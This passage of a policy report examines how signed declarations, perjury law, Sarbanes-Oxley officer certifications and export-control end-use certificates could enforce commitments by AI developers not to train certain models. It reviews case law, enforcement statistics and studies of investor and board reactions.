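The Supreme Court set out the usual test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer that it was a copy. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. An executive who notices thousands of unexplained chips in use and tells staff not to report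 on them probably meets the test, but one who trusts a dishonest deputy and never thinks to ask does not.

Many signers add a knowledge qualifier, such as "to my knowledge, we have not trained such a model". Prosecutors must prove what the signer knew or believed even without the qualifier, so it makes less difference to a criminal case than it may appear. It matters mainly when an executive has no belief about whether a training run took place. An executive in that position who swears flatly that there was no run has arguably sworn to something they do "not believe to be true", the wording of section 1621, while one who swears only that they know of no run has told the truth.

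The qualifier could also make the two-witness rule harder to satisfy. "I know of no such run" is false only if the signer did know of one, so prosecutors might need evidence to support the engineer's account of the corridor conversation, although courts accept circumstantial evidence about a person's beliefs. Adding "after reasonable inquiry" restores some of the signer's risk, because the signer then also claims to have made an inquiry, and it is fairly easy to find out whether anyone did.

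### Officers who did not know

Some American laws punish senior managers without proof of knowledge, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from federal food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, without proof that he knew about the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and a rodent-infested warehouse. The Court held that an officer is guilty if their position gave them the authority to prevent or correct the violation and they failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

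Park was fined $250, but judges have since imposed harsher penalties. After eggs from an Iowa company spread salmonella in 2010, a court sent two of its executives to jail for three months each, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine punishes an officer for the violation itself rather than for a lie about it. An AI law based on it could make a chief executive liable for any forbidden training run inside the company, even if no one had signed a statement. Prosecutors would not have to reconstruct private conversations, and executives would have a strong reason to find out what their staff were doing. But courts have accepted such liability mainly for minor offences with short sentences, and may resist it for a crime that carries five years in prison. Such a law would also increase the risk to honest executives. In 2024, critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill,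 feared prosecution for honest mistakes even though its perjury clause would have required a deliberate lie.

### Civil claims

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. Half-truths can count as fraud. A rival that paused its own training because it believed a false declaration could sue the signer and the company. It would have to show that it reasonably relied on the declaration and lost money as a result, and a court might struggle to value six months of lost progress. Investors who bought shares at an inflated price have a simpler loss to prove, and federal securities law covers statements that mislead by omitting important facts.

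If the developer sells to the government, the False Claims Act may apply. It punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without checking is at greater risk than under the perjury laws. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and generally keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. This gives engineers a reason to come forward, which raises *p*.

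The leading case on false certifications is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died after treatment at a mental health clinic where unlicensed and unsupervised staff saw patients. The clinic had billed a public health programme using codes for particular services and types of staff, without disclosing that it was breaking the rules on staff qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent if its omissions make its specific statements misleading. Bronston's answer about Zurich was a similar omission. The Court also made the materiality test demanding. If the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, this is strong evidence that the violation did not matter to it.

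An agency could therefore make its AI contracts conditional on a declaration that the developer has not trained or deployed a particular model, and stop paying any developer that breaks the condition. The Act would mostly not apply to a developer with no federal contracts or grants.

### Can a government demand the statement?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. If a law makes a training run a crime, an executive who ordered one could refuse to sign a declaration about it, because a truthful answer would be a confession. The amendment does not protect lying, however. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents asked a union official whether he had taken money from a company, and he falsely said no. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under section 1001 and rejected an exception for simple denials of guilt.

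Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court held that a company facing official questions must appoint someone who can answer them without incriminating themselves. The government still gets its answers, but a guilty chief executive may have a constitutional reason to let someone else sign. A government could avoid this problem by making the forbidden training run a civil violation and keeping criminal penalties for lying about it. It could also treat a refusal to sign as grounds for an inspection.

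The First Amendment limits what a government can make companies say. Courts are most lenient when a law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own products or services. *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* concerned a rule on minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule could require companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 and again in 2015, an appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement, which in its view made companies confess to having blood on their hands. The court left in place their duty to investigate where their minerals came from and to file reports.

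In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. The judges thought it forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. Another California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal judge found in March 2026 that this law probably does not violate the First Amendment, because it gives customers information about a product. The developer xAI has appealed, and LawAI, a research institute, notes that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

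On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked mandatory reports on other indirect emissions and on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the blocked requirements as likely unconstitutional, so the ruling is not final.

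The statement "We have trained no model above 10^26 operations since January" resembles a company's report of its own emissions more than a forecast of risk or a confession of guilt. A law requiring it would probably be legally safer than one requiring an executive to declare the company's models "safe" or its conduct "responsible". Sending the statement to a regulator rather than the public may also help, since the conflict minerals rule failed because of what it required companies to tell consumers.

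### Statutory declarations in England

English law has a close equivalent to the American statement under penalty of perjury. In a statutory declaration, the signer "solemnly and sincerely" declares that something is true before a solicitor or another authorised person, but without an oath. Under the Perjury Act 1911, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a declaration that is false in a material particular faces up to two years in prison, compared with up to seven for perjury in court. As under section 1621, one witness alone cannot prove that the statement was false. But English law does not have the American five-year limit on bringing charges, so an executive could be charged whenever the training run came to light.

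The Statutory Declarations Act 1835 also lets people make such declarations when no other law requires one. Two AI companies in London could therefore agree to exchange statutory declarations every quarter, and an executive who knowingly signed a false one would risk prison even if no regulator had asked for the declaration.

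## How do Sarbanes-Oxley certifications work, and did they change anything?

Since August 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every American company with publicly traded shares have had to vouch personally each quarter for what the company tells investors. This is probably the largest test so far of officer certification, in which the law requires a named senior executive to sign. It resembles an AI developer's situation more closely than the laboratory experiments do, because the signers run large companies, have good lawyers and can gain or lose millions of dollars by what they sign.

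The requirement comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Senior executives at both companies said they had not known the accounts were false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote the detailed rules. Officers who signed a company's reports could already be liable for false statements in them, according to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), but the new certificates made it harder for them to claim they had not known.

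### What the two officers sign

Each officer signs two certificates, one under section 302 of the act and one under section 906. The section 302 form, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets out in full, has five numbered statements:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.
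3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows.
4. The two officers are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them or supervised their design, and have evaluated whether its disclosure controls work. The report gives their conclusions and any important recent changes to its financial controls.
5. The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls. They have also reported any fraud, however small, by managers or by other employees with a significant role in those controls.

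The second statement covers half-truths, so an answer like Samuel Bronston's about his Swiss bank accounts could violate it. The third requires more than compliance with accounting rules, because in the SEC's view accounts can follow every rule and still fail to present a company fairly.

The phrase "based on my knowledge" qualifies the second and third statements but not the fourth. A chief executive whose staff have hidden a fraud can therefore truthfully sign that they know of no false figures. In the fourth statement, they certify that they evaluated the controls, and they can hardly be mistaken about whether they did. The form thus combines a claim about the whole company, which the signer may not be able to check, with claims about the signer's own conduct.

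Officers must sign the certification themselves and may not change its wording, even trivially. They therefore cannot add qualifications, and a missing or altered certification is easy to notice.

The section 906 certificate is shorter and carries the criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, both officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. The section does not define "wilfully", but in criminal law it usually means the person knew they were breaking the law.

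| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer vouches for | The report and the controls behind it | The report |
| Knowledge qualifier | On the report's accuracy, but not on responsibility for the controls | None in the required text, but the crime requires knowledge |
| Who enforces it | The SEC, in civil cases | Federal prosecutors |
| Possible consequences | Fines, repayment of gains, a ban on running public companies | Up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful |

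The criminal section penalizes only officers who certify falsely, even though its heading refers to the "failure" of officers to certify. An officer who refuses to sign still leaves the company with an incomplete report, which is likely to alarm investors and the SEC.

### What stands behind the signature

A chief executive cannot check every invoice in a company of 50,000 people, so the act requires the company to build a system that brings important information to the people who sign. Under the eCFR's *Controls and procedures*, these "disclosure controls" must ensure that the company records whatever it has to report and passes it to senior management in time. Managers must evaluate the controls every quarter, with both certifying officers taking part.

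The SEC let each company design its own procedures, since companies differ. It recommended a committee to decide what the company must disclose, perhaps including the chief accountant, the senior lawyer and the head of risk management. It also warned that it could act against a company for failing to maintain or review its procedures, even if every published figure was correct. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep complete records of their computing. Regulators could then act over missing records without proving that a secret training run took place.

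At most large companies, the heads of divisions and their finance managers sign internal statements before the chief executive signs. They state that the figures from their part of the company are right and that they have reported any problems. The act does not mention these sub-certifications, which may go down through several levels of management. They help an honest chief executive, because a manager who might have kept quiet about a problem has to lie about it in writing. They also give investigators a record of who said what.

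Sub-certifications could also protect a careless chief executive, who could blame the subordinates who signed them. The SEC resisted this early on. By April 2004 it had brought a case in which a company's leaders seemed to have relied on little more than the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president, whose job included checking the filings. Securities lawyers took the case as a warning that a subordinate's assurance alone is not enough.

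In theory, a long chain of signatures also makes a conspiracy harder to maintain. Suppose 15 managers know about a fraud and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing to sign in a given quarter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, in a quarter and almost 100% over a year. The real chances are probably lower, because managers who work for the same boss, have the same share options and have already signed once do not decide independently.

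### The case against Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that five former finance chiefs testified against him. One of the five, William Owens, had secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy for the FBI.

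In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts. Prosecutors had started with 85 counts and cut them to 58 before the trial (The Seattle Times, *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy*, 2005).

The verdict is weaker evidence against officer certification than it may appear. The law professor John Coffee told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the Sarbanes-Oxley charge was only one of the 36 counts. The jury also rejected the ordinary fraud charges, which likewise depended on what Scrushy knew. His lawyers had portrayed Owens as the mastermind. Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. To prove that he knew, prosecutors needed jurors to believe people who had themselves confessed to fraud. An AI company's chief executive could similarly attack the testimony of a research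 director who had helped to hide a training run.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC first ordered executives to swear to their accounts. The SEC's civil complaint alleges that this worried Scrushy's fellow senior officers, who discussed the fraud with him. He allegedly agreed to stop inflating future earnings, but in August he swore that the existing accounts were accurate. If this is right, the prospect of an oath discouraged new lies but did not produce a confession, because telling the truth about the old accounts would have exposed everyone involved.

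Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, was the first person to tell the government about the fraud. He pleaded guilty to several offences, including falsely certifying a financial report, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison, according to *Former HealthSouth CFO Gets 27 Months*. Three other finance chiefs had by then received much lighter sentences, which *CFO* magazine lists as three months in prison, one week in prison, and home detention with probation. An appeals court later threw out the one-week sentence as too lenient. Owens, the main prosecution witness, got five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-HealthSouth CFO Sentenced* (2005). These sentences would not encourage an engineer who has signed a false sub-certification to come forward.

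Scrushy still settled the SEC's civil claims for $81 million in 2007, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth executive sentenced to 5 months in prison* (2010). In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a shareholder lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower than at his criminal trial. He also went to prison, but for bribery in an unrelated case.

### How often do false certificates lead to punishment?

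The criminal penalties have produced few convictions. Plourd (2007) reports that the Corporate Fraud Task Force, which the government set up in July 2002, counted 1,236 convictions in its first five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three of the finance chiefs were convicted of directly violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The count leaves out some famous cases, including those against the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom, because other prosecutors handled them.

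The SEC has also brought few civil cases over officer certificates. *Unflexed Muscle*, a March 2025 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarizes a study of section 302 enforcement by Marc Steinberg, a law professor, and A.B. Steinberg, then a law student. They found that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions over these certificates from 2020 to 2024. It filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 and 2024 alone. In the rule's history, the SEC has apparently brought only one case based solely on a knowingly false certificate. It has never brought a case based solely on a negligently false one, even though the Steinbergs think the rule covers negligence.

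Enforcement has usually targeted the heads of small companies. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement against the top officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, as "nearly nonexistent". Many frontier AI developers are among the most valuable companies in the world, or belong to them, so a regulator that hesitates to sue the head of a large bank or retailer may also hesitate to sue the head of a leading AI company.

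We can't work out *c*, the chance of punishment after discovery, from these counts. Officers sign tens of thousands of certificates a year and most are presumably true, so a low number of cases could partly reflect a low number of lies. The share of knowingly false certificates that led to a penalty would be more useful, but nobody can count the lies that were never found.

There have also been few certification cases because prosecutors gain little by adding the charge. An officer who knowingly certifies false accounts has nearly always committed securities fraud as well, and the securities fraud offence that Congress created in the same act carries up to 25 years in prison, compared with 20 for false certification. The task force used the new fraud offence in more than 50 cases. Steinberg and Steinberg likewise found that the SEC treats the certificate as an extra claim in fraud cases.

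A declaration about AI training could be different. Training a large model in secret may break no law except the one that requires the declaration, particularly if the promise was only an agreement between companies. The false signature would then be the main charge, or the only one. Stand-alone certification cases are rare, which is a worrying precedent, but this does not show that prosecutors would ignore the lie when they had nothing else to charge.

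A few cases suggest that certifications can be useful even without proof of a large fraud. World Services Group describes a 2014 action that the SEC brought against the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a small computer-equipment company, over their statements about its internal controls. The chief executive allegedly said he had taken part in assessing those controls when he had not. To prove that such a statement is false, the SEC only has to establish what one person did. The same is true of a claim to have made a reasonable inquiry.

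In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who sign false Sarbanes-Oxley certifications as well as officers who fail to file them, according to FindLaw's *US Sec. & Exchange Comm'n v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had accused the former chief executive and finance chief of a water-treatment company of reporting millions of dollars in revenue that never arrived. An officer needs a sufficient basis for believing that the certification is accurate. According to JD Supra, the majority did not decide whether the SEC must also prove a guilty state of mind, though one judge would have required at least recklessness.

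The same ruling also strengthened section 304 of the act. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses and share profits they received in the year after the false report. The court held that this applies even if other people committed the misconduct. Section 304 therefore reduces *G*, the gain from a false report in the signer's calculation, and the SEC can use it without proving what the officer knew. It would be less effective against a founder whose reward for a secret training run is a lasting technical lead.

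### Did investors believe the oath?

Executives first had to swear to their accounts a few weeks before Congress passed the act. The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, issued on 27 June 2002, required the top two officers of large companies to state under oath either that their recent reports were accurate or why they could not swear to that. The order covered 947 companies, each with revenues above $1.2 billion, and the SEC published the replies.

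The deadline for most of these companies was 14 August. About a week before, officers at only 87 of 704 companies had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*, but nearly all eventually did. The SEC (2002) counted 691 companies with reports due that day, and the officers of 16 filed explanations or other wording instead of the standard oath. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, said the procedure had achieved "the desired effect".

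The order gave economists a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but can study almost as if they had. If investors learn something new from an oath, share prices should rise at companies whose officers swear and fall at the others. Researchers usually look for "abnormal returns", the part of a day's price change that movements in the wider market do not explain.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that by their count faced the August deadline. They found no abnormal stock return either for companies whose officers certified or for those whose officers missed the deadline. Haslem told Yeager, in an interview in *FSU researcher*, that this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy or known to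 have accounting problems.

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Suppose investors thought that 95% of the companies had honest accounts and expected half of the dishonest ones to sign anyway. A signature would raise their confidence in a company's accounts from 95% to only 97.4%, which might be too small a change to detect in share prices. A refusal should have caused a larger change, but the refusals came from companies that investors already distrusted. HealthSouth's officers signed, and the public did not learn of the company's fraud until the following March.

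Other researchers did find a reaction. In a 2006 study of the same order, Chang and colleagues found positive abnormal returns for companies whose officers certified. In a 2003 letter to the SEC about his research with David Lont, Griffin reported that share prices moved more than usual around the order, the passage of the act and the first certificates. Griffin and Lont measured the size of price changes but not their direction, so their result shows that investors paid attention, but not that the oath reassured them. Griffin thought investors were unsure what the new rules would cost.

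Griffin and Lont also criticised the study by Bhattacharya and his colleagues. Some of its tests adjusted for how much share prices normally move, but the period it used as normal included the days around certification, which would make an unusual reaction on those days harder to find. The study also did not separate the effect of certification from that of the earnings announcements some companies made at about the same time. Its comparison of companies that certified with those that did not was weak, because many of the companies that had not certified were only late in certifying.

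The clearest positive result concerns banks. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 companies that own banks, whose chief executives all certified on time. Their shares rose by an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected on the day they certified, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and shares of the banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle interprets this to mean that investors saw the first two oaths and guessed that the rest would follow. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gives a total of 0.85% to 1%, or up to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

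This total depends on including 31 July, but two checks support it. The next 25 largest banking companies, which were too small to be covered by the SEC's order, had no abnormal returns on the same days. The gains also tended to be larger at banks that outsiders found hard to assess, such as those with many risky loans or disagreement between credit rating agencies. The comparison with smaller banks is imperfect because section 906 took effect on 30 July and applied to their next quarterly reports too, so they avoided only the separate, published oath.

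Banks may have reacted differently from other companies because investors knew less about them. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether thousands of borrowers will repay their loans, so a bank's denial that anything is wrong can change investors' beliefs more. An AI developer's training runs are even harder to observe, which suggests that a declaration could carry more information than the average certificate did in 2002. However, the bankers' oath might have been worth less without government examiners, who already had access to the banks' books and gave bankers some reason to fear that a lie would be noticed.

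### Who lost their jobs afterwards?

An executive may fear dismissal more than prosecution, since dismissal is much more common. When a company has to correct accounts it has already published, which is called a restatement, its officers had certified something that was materially wrong. The board can dismiss them without proving that they knew about the error.

*The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) examined whether boards became more willing to do this after 2002. It compared small companies on either side of a legal threshold. Companies with more than $75 million in publicly held shares had to comply with section 404 of the act, which requires outside experts to review a company's internal controls. Companies below the threshold were exempt, but chief executives in both groups had to sign the certificates.

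The researchers report that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive within a year of a restatement, while companies subject to section 404 became 26% less likely. They think that complying with the strictest part of the law gave companies an official respectability that protected the chief executive when something went wrong, while exempt companies lacked it and had to show the public that they were taking action. There was no similar change for finance chiefs, who have more to do with the accounts but attract less attention.

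The raw numbers are much less dramatic:

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from section 404 | 1 of 6 chief executives replaced (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

In the second group, the rate of dismissals hardly changed. The 26% fall appears only after statistical adjustments for company size, press coverage and other factors. Both headline figures are in percentage points, and the 45 appears to measure how far the two groups moved apart rather than the increase among exempt companies. The earlier period included six exempt companies, so one more dismissal would have doubled their starting rate. In a separate study of a broader set of companies, Pozner and colleagues found that the act made boards more likely to replace a chief executive after a restatement.

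The study is about the review of controls and cannot show what effect signing had, since everyone signed. But it raises the awkward possibility that, under a system of AI declarations, a chief executive who could point to a formal process with records and internal sign-offs could more easily survive the discovery of a forbidden training run than one who had only given a personal promise.

### Did the accounts become more honest?

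Investors' reactions and dismissals are only indirect evidence on the main question, which is whether executives who have to sign tell fewer lies. If accounts became more accurate after 2002, the effect of the signature is very hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time. The act also created a new regulator for auditors, gave audit committees more power, protected whistleblowers and lengthened prison sentences. Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, collapsed. In 2003 the SEC even adopted the reports on internal controls and a revised version of the certificates in a single rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*.

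Researchers also had almost no non-signers to compare with the signers. For a few weeks, only companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue had to swear the SEC's oath, but section 906 covered all public companies from 30 July and section 302 from 29 August. Companies publish annual accounts too rarely for such a short gap to reveal a change in honesty.

Restatements became more common for several years after 2002 and peaked in 2006. This could mean that accounts were getting worse, or that auditors and frightened executives were finding more old errors, so counting restatements does not solve the problem.

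The threshold for section 404 allows a better comparison, though of internal control reviews rather than certificates. The economist Peter Iliev found in 2010 that small companies that had to comply with section 404 reported their earnings more cautiously than similar companies that could delay. Compliance was expensive, and on balance it reduced the companies' market value. Officers on both sides of the threshold had signed certificates, so the difference in reporting must come from the reviews, which seem to have improved the accounts beyond whatever the signatures had achieved. Nobody has measured the effect of the signatures alone as cleanly.

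Executives may also have changed how they manipulated earnings. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys distinguished two methods. A company can adjust the estimates in its accounts, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Or it can change what it does, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. They found that manipulation of estimates increased until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions did the opposite.

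The act may not have caused the whole fall, because manipulation of estimates had been unusually high during the scandals and might have declined anyway. But the shift makes sense for executives who have to certify the accounts. A company that cuts its research budget to reach an earnings target really has spent less, so its chief executive can certify the resulting figure with little fear of prosecution. An AI developer could similarly divide a forbidden training run into several smaller ones, each just below the limit, so that its chief executive could truthfully deny that the company had trained anything above it.

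## What do export-control end-use certificates show about signed promises of non-use?

American courts can usually reach the officers who sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates for their own companies, but export controls often depend on signers who are much harder to reach. An advanced chip or an aircraft engine may be as useful to a foreign army as to a civilian buyer, and the seller loses track of it soon after it leaves the country. Governments therefore ask for an end-use certificate, a signed statement in which the buyer says what the goods will and will not be used for, and by whom. As in an AI developer's declaration, the signer denies something that outsiders can hardly observe.

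### Who signs what?

Suppose an American company wants to sell military aircraft engines to a repair firm in Malaysia. It needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports with possible military uses. Under the Bureau's *Part 748*, only someone in the United States can apply, so the seller applies. The seller has to name everyone involved in the deal, and the licence is void if it leaves anyone out.

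The Malaysian firm signs a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, on its own letterhead or on the bureau's Form BIS-711. The ultimate consignee is whoever actually receives the goods abroad. If another company is buying them, both must sign. The eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the statement for certain major military equipment going anywhere except China, and lets the bureau require one for other goods. For China, the usual document is a statement issued by the Chinese government. Some sellers also write their own certificates for buyers to sign.

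The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* sets out what the statement must contain. The signer must describe what it will do with the goods and in which country, or say that it does not know, and certify that these facts are true to the best of its knowledge. It must also promise not to resell or re-export the goods to an unapproved country, or to anyone it has reason to believe will use them in a way that breaks American rules. Those rules restrict sales to companies on several government lists and, for some countries, sales for military use. The promise therefore covers these restrictions even though they do not appear on the form.

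The person who signs an end-use certificate must have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the company and the power to control what happens to the goods, and cannot delegate the signing. This prevents a dishonest company from choosing a signer who doesn't know the facts.

The export rules apply even to promises that were sincere when made. A signer whose intentions change must promptly send the seller a new statement, and the regulations treat every certification as in effect until the signer reports a change. A buyer who honestly promised not to resell the engines, but later decides to, breaks the rules by not reporting the change. An AI law could treat a developer's promise not to train a model the same way.

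The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids making false or misleading certifications to the bureau, directly or through someone else, so it covers a form that a buyer hands to the seller. A person who wilfully breaks the act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, compared with up to five years in prison under the general false-statement law. The bureau can also impose a civil penalty of about $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and can ban the offender from American exports.

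Actual sentences can be far lower, as in the Saffarinia case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists one man, prosecuted under a different law, who had filed false export documents for an operation smuggling stolen vehicles. He got six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine.

### What must the seller do about warning signs?

Under the bureau's guidance, exporters have no general duty to check what a customer tells them unless they see "red flags", such as a customer that is reluctant to discuss how it will use the goods or that orders equipment unsuited to its business. For AI chips, one red flag is a data centre operator that cannot show it has enough electricity and cooling to run them.

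Once a red flag appears, the seller has to make inquiries. If the answers do not resolve it, the seller should drop the sale or report what it knows to the bureau. Refusing to inquire is no defence, because the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the bureau can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts. A signed certificate therefore protects the seller only as long as there are no red flags.

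### How often does anyone check?

The bureau makes two kinds of visit, called end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer before the goods leave to find out whether it is a genuine business. In a post-shipment verification, the official looks for the goods and asks how the buyer is using them.

In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, or roughly one for every 560 of the approximately 30,500 licence applications it handled in calendar 2025. Its export control officers abroad did about 88% of all the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each did about 135 checks. The bureau has since asked Congress for 40 more officers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

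Some end-use checks are inconclusive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned goods that might reach Russia or Belarus.

| Result | Number | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% | The buyer was following the rules |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% | There were signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong hands |
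| Unverified | 94 | 14% | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found |

These shares do not measure how many end-use certificates are false, because the bureau tries to pick suspicious shipments to check. The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*.

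Inspections in China are rarer still. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 174 post-shipment verifications for about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. The total appears to include ordinary goods that don't need inspection, so the rate for sensitive goods is presumably higher. Of 642 verifications the bureau approved over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit. Officials had never carried out 23 of those, and had carried out most of the other 76 without rating the results.

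A bad result does not always have consequences either. The bureau is supposed to put every unverified company on an internal watch list, so that its later licence applications get extra scrutiny. Of the 94 unverified cases in the Russia audit, 15 never led to a listing and 23 led to one only after more than a year. The bureau also has a public Unverified List, and a company on it may have to sign a further statement agreeing to cooperate with inspections. Only 8 of the 94 cases led to a listing there. One company had ignored the bureau's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The inspecting officer recommended listing it, but the bureau did not.

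The bureau objected to the China audit's conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, saying visits are only one part of its work, but it agreed to improve how it tracks the visits.

### What must a seller certify before sending AI chips to China?

Until January 2026, the bureau normally refused licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets it consider applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower performance that were already on sale in the United States. The American applicant has to provide a long certification with supporting information. Some of it is much easier to check than the rest:

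| What the applicant certifies or reports | Who is in a position to know |
|---|---|
| The chips perform as described and stay within the limits | An independent American laboratory, which tests samples before export |
| Sales to China will not delay American orders, and the computing power sent to China and Macau is at most half of that sold to American customers | The applicant, from its own records |
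| The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no military user or listed company will have them or use them remotely | Mainly the buyer |
| Which customers in China, Russia and several other places will use the chips remotely | Mainly the buyer |
| A buyer that rents out computing will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed customers without permission | The buyer and its customers |

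The last item comes close to a declaration of refraining about AI itself, because in it someone promises not to do certain things with a trained model. The applicant must "verify" it but may do so through the buyer, so an American company can sign a statement that relies on what a Chinese company has told it. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by any method it thinks appropriate. A laboratory can measure a chip in an afternoon, but finding out two years later who received a copy of a model would be far harder.

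### Two cases of alleged false certificates

According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other restricted country.

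The deal began to fail when English asked the seller to copy two associates into emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company in China, and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The sale fell through after the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai customer and could not. The following April, English allegedly signed an "End User Certification" for a second Thai company that wanted 500 servers, but that sale also failed.

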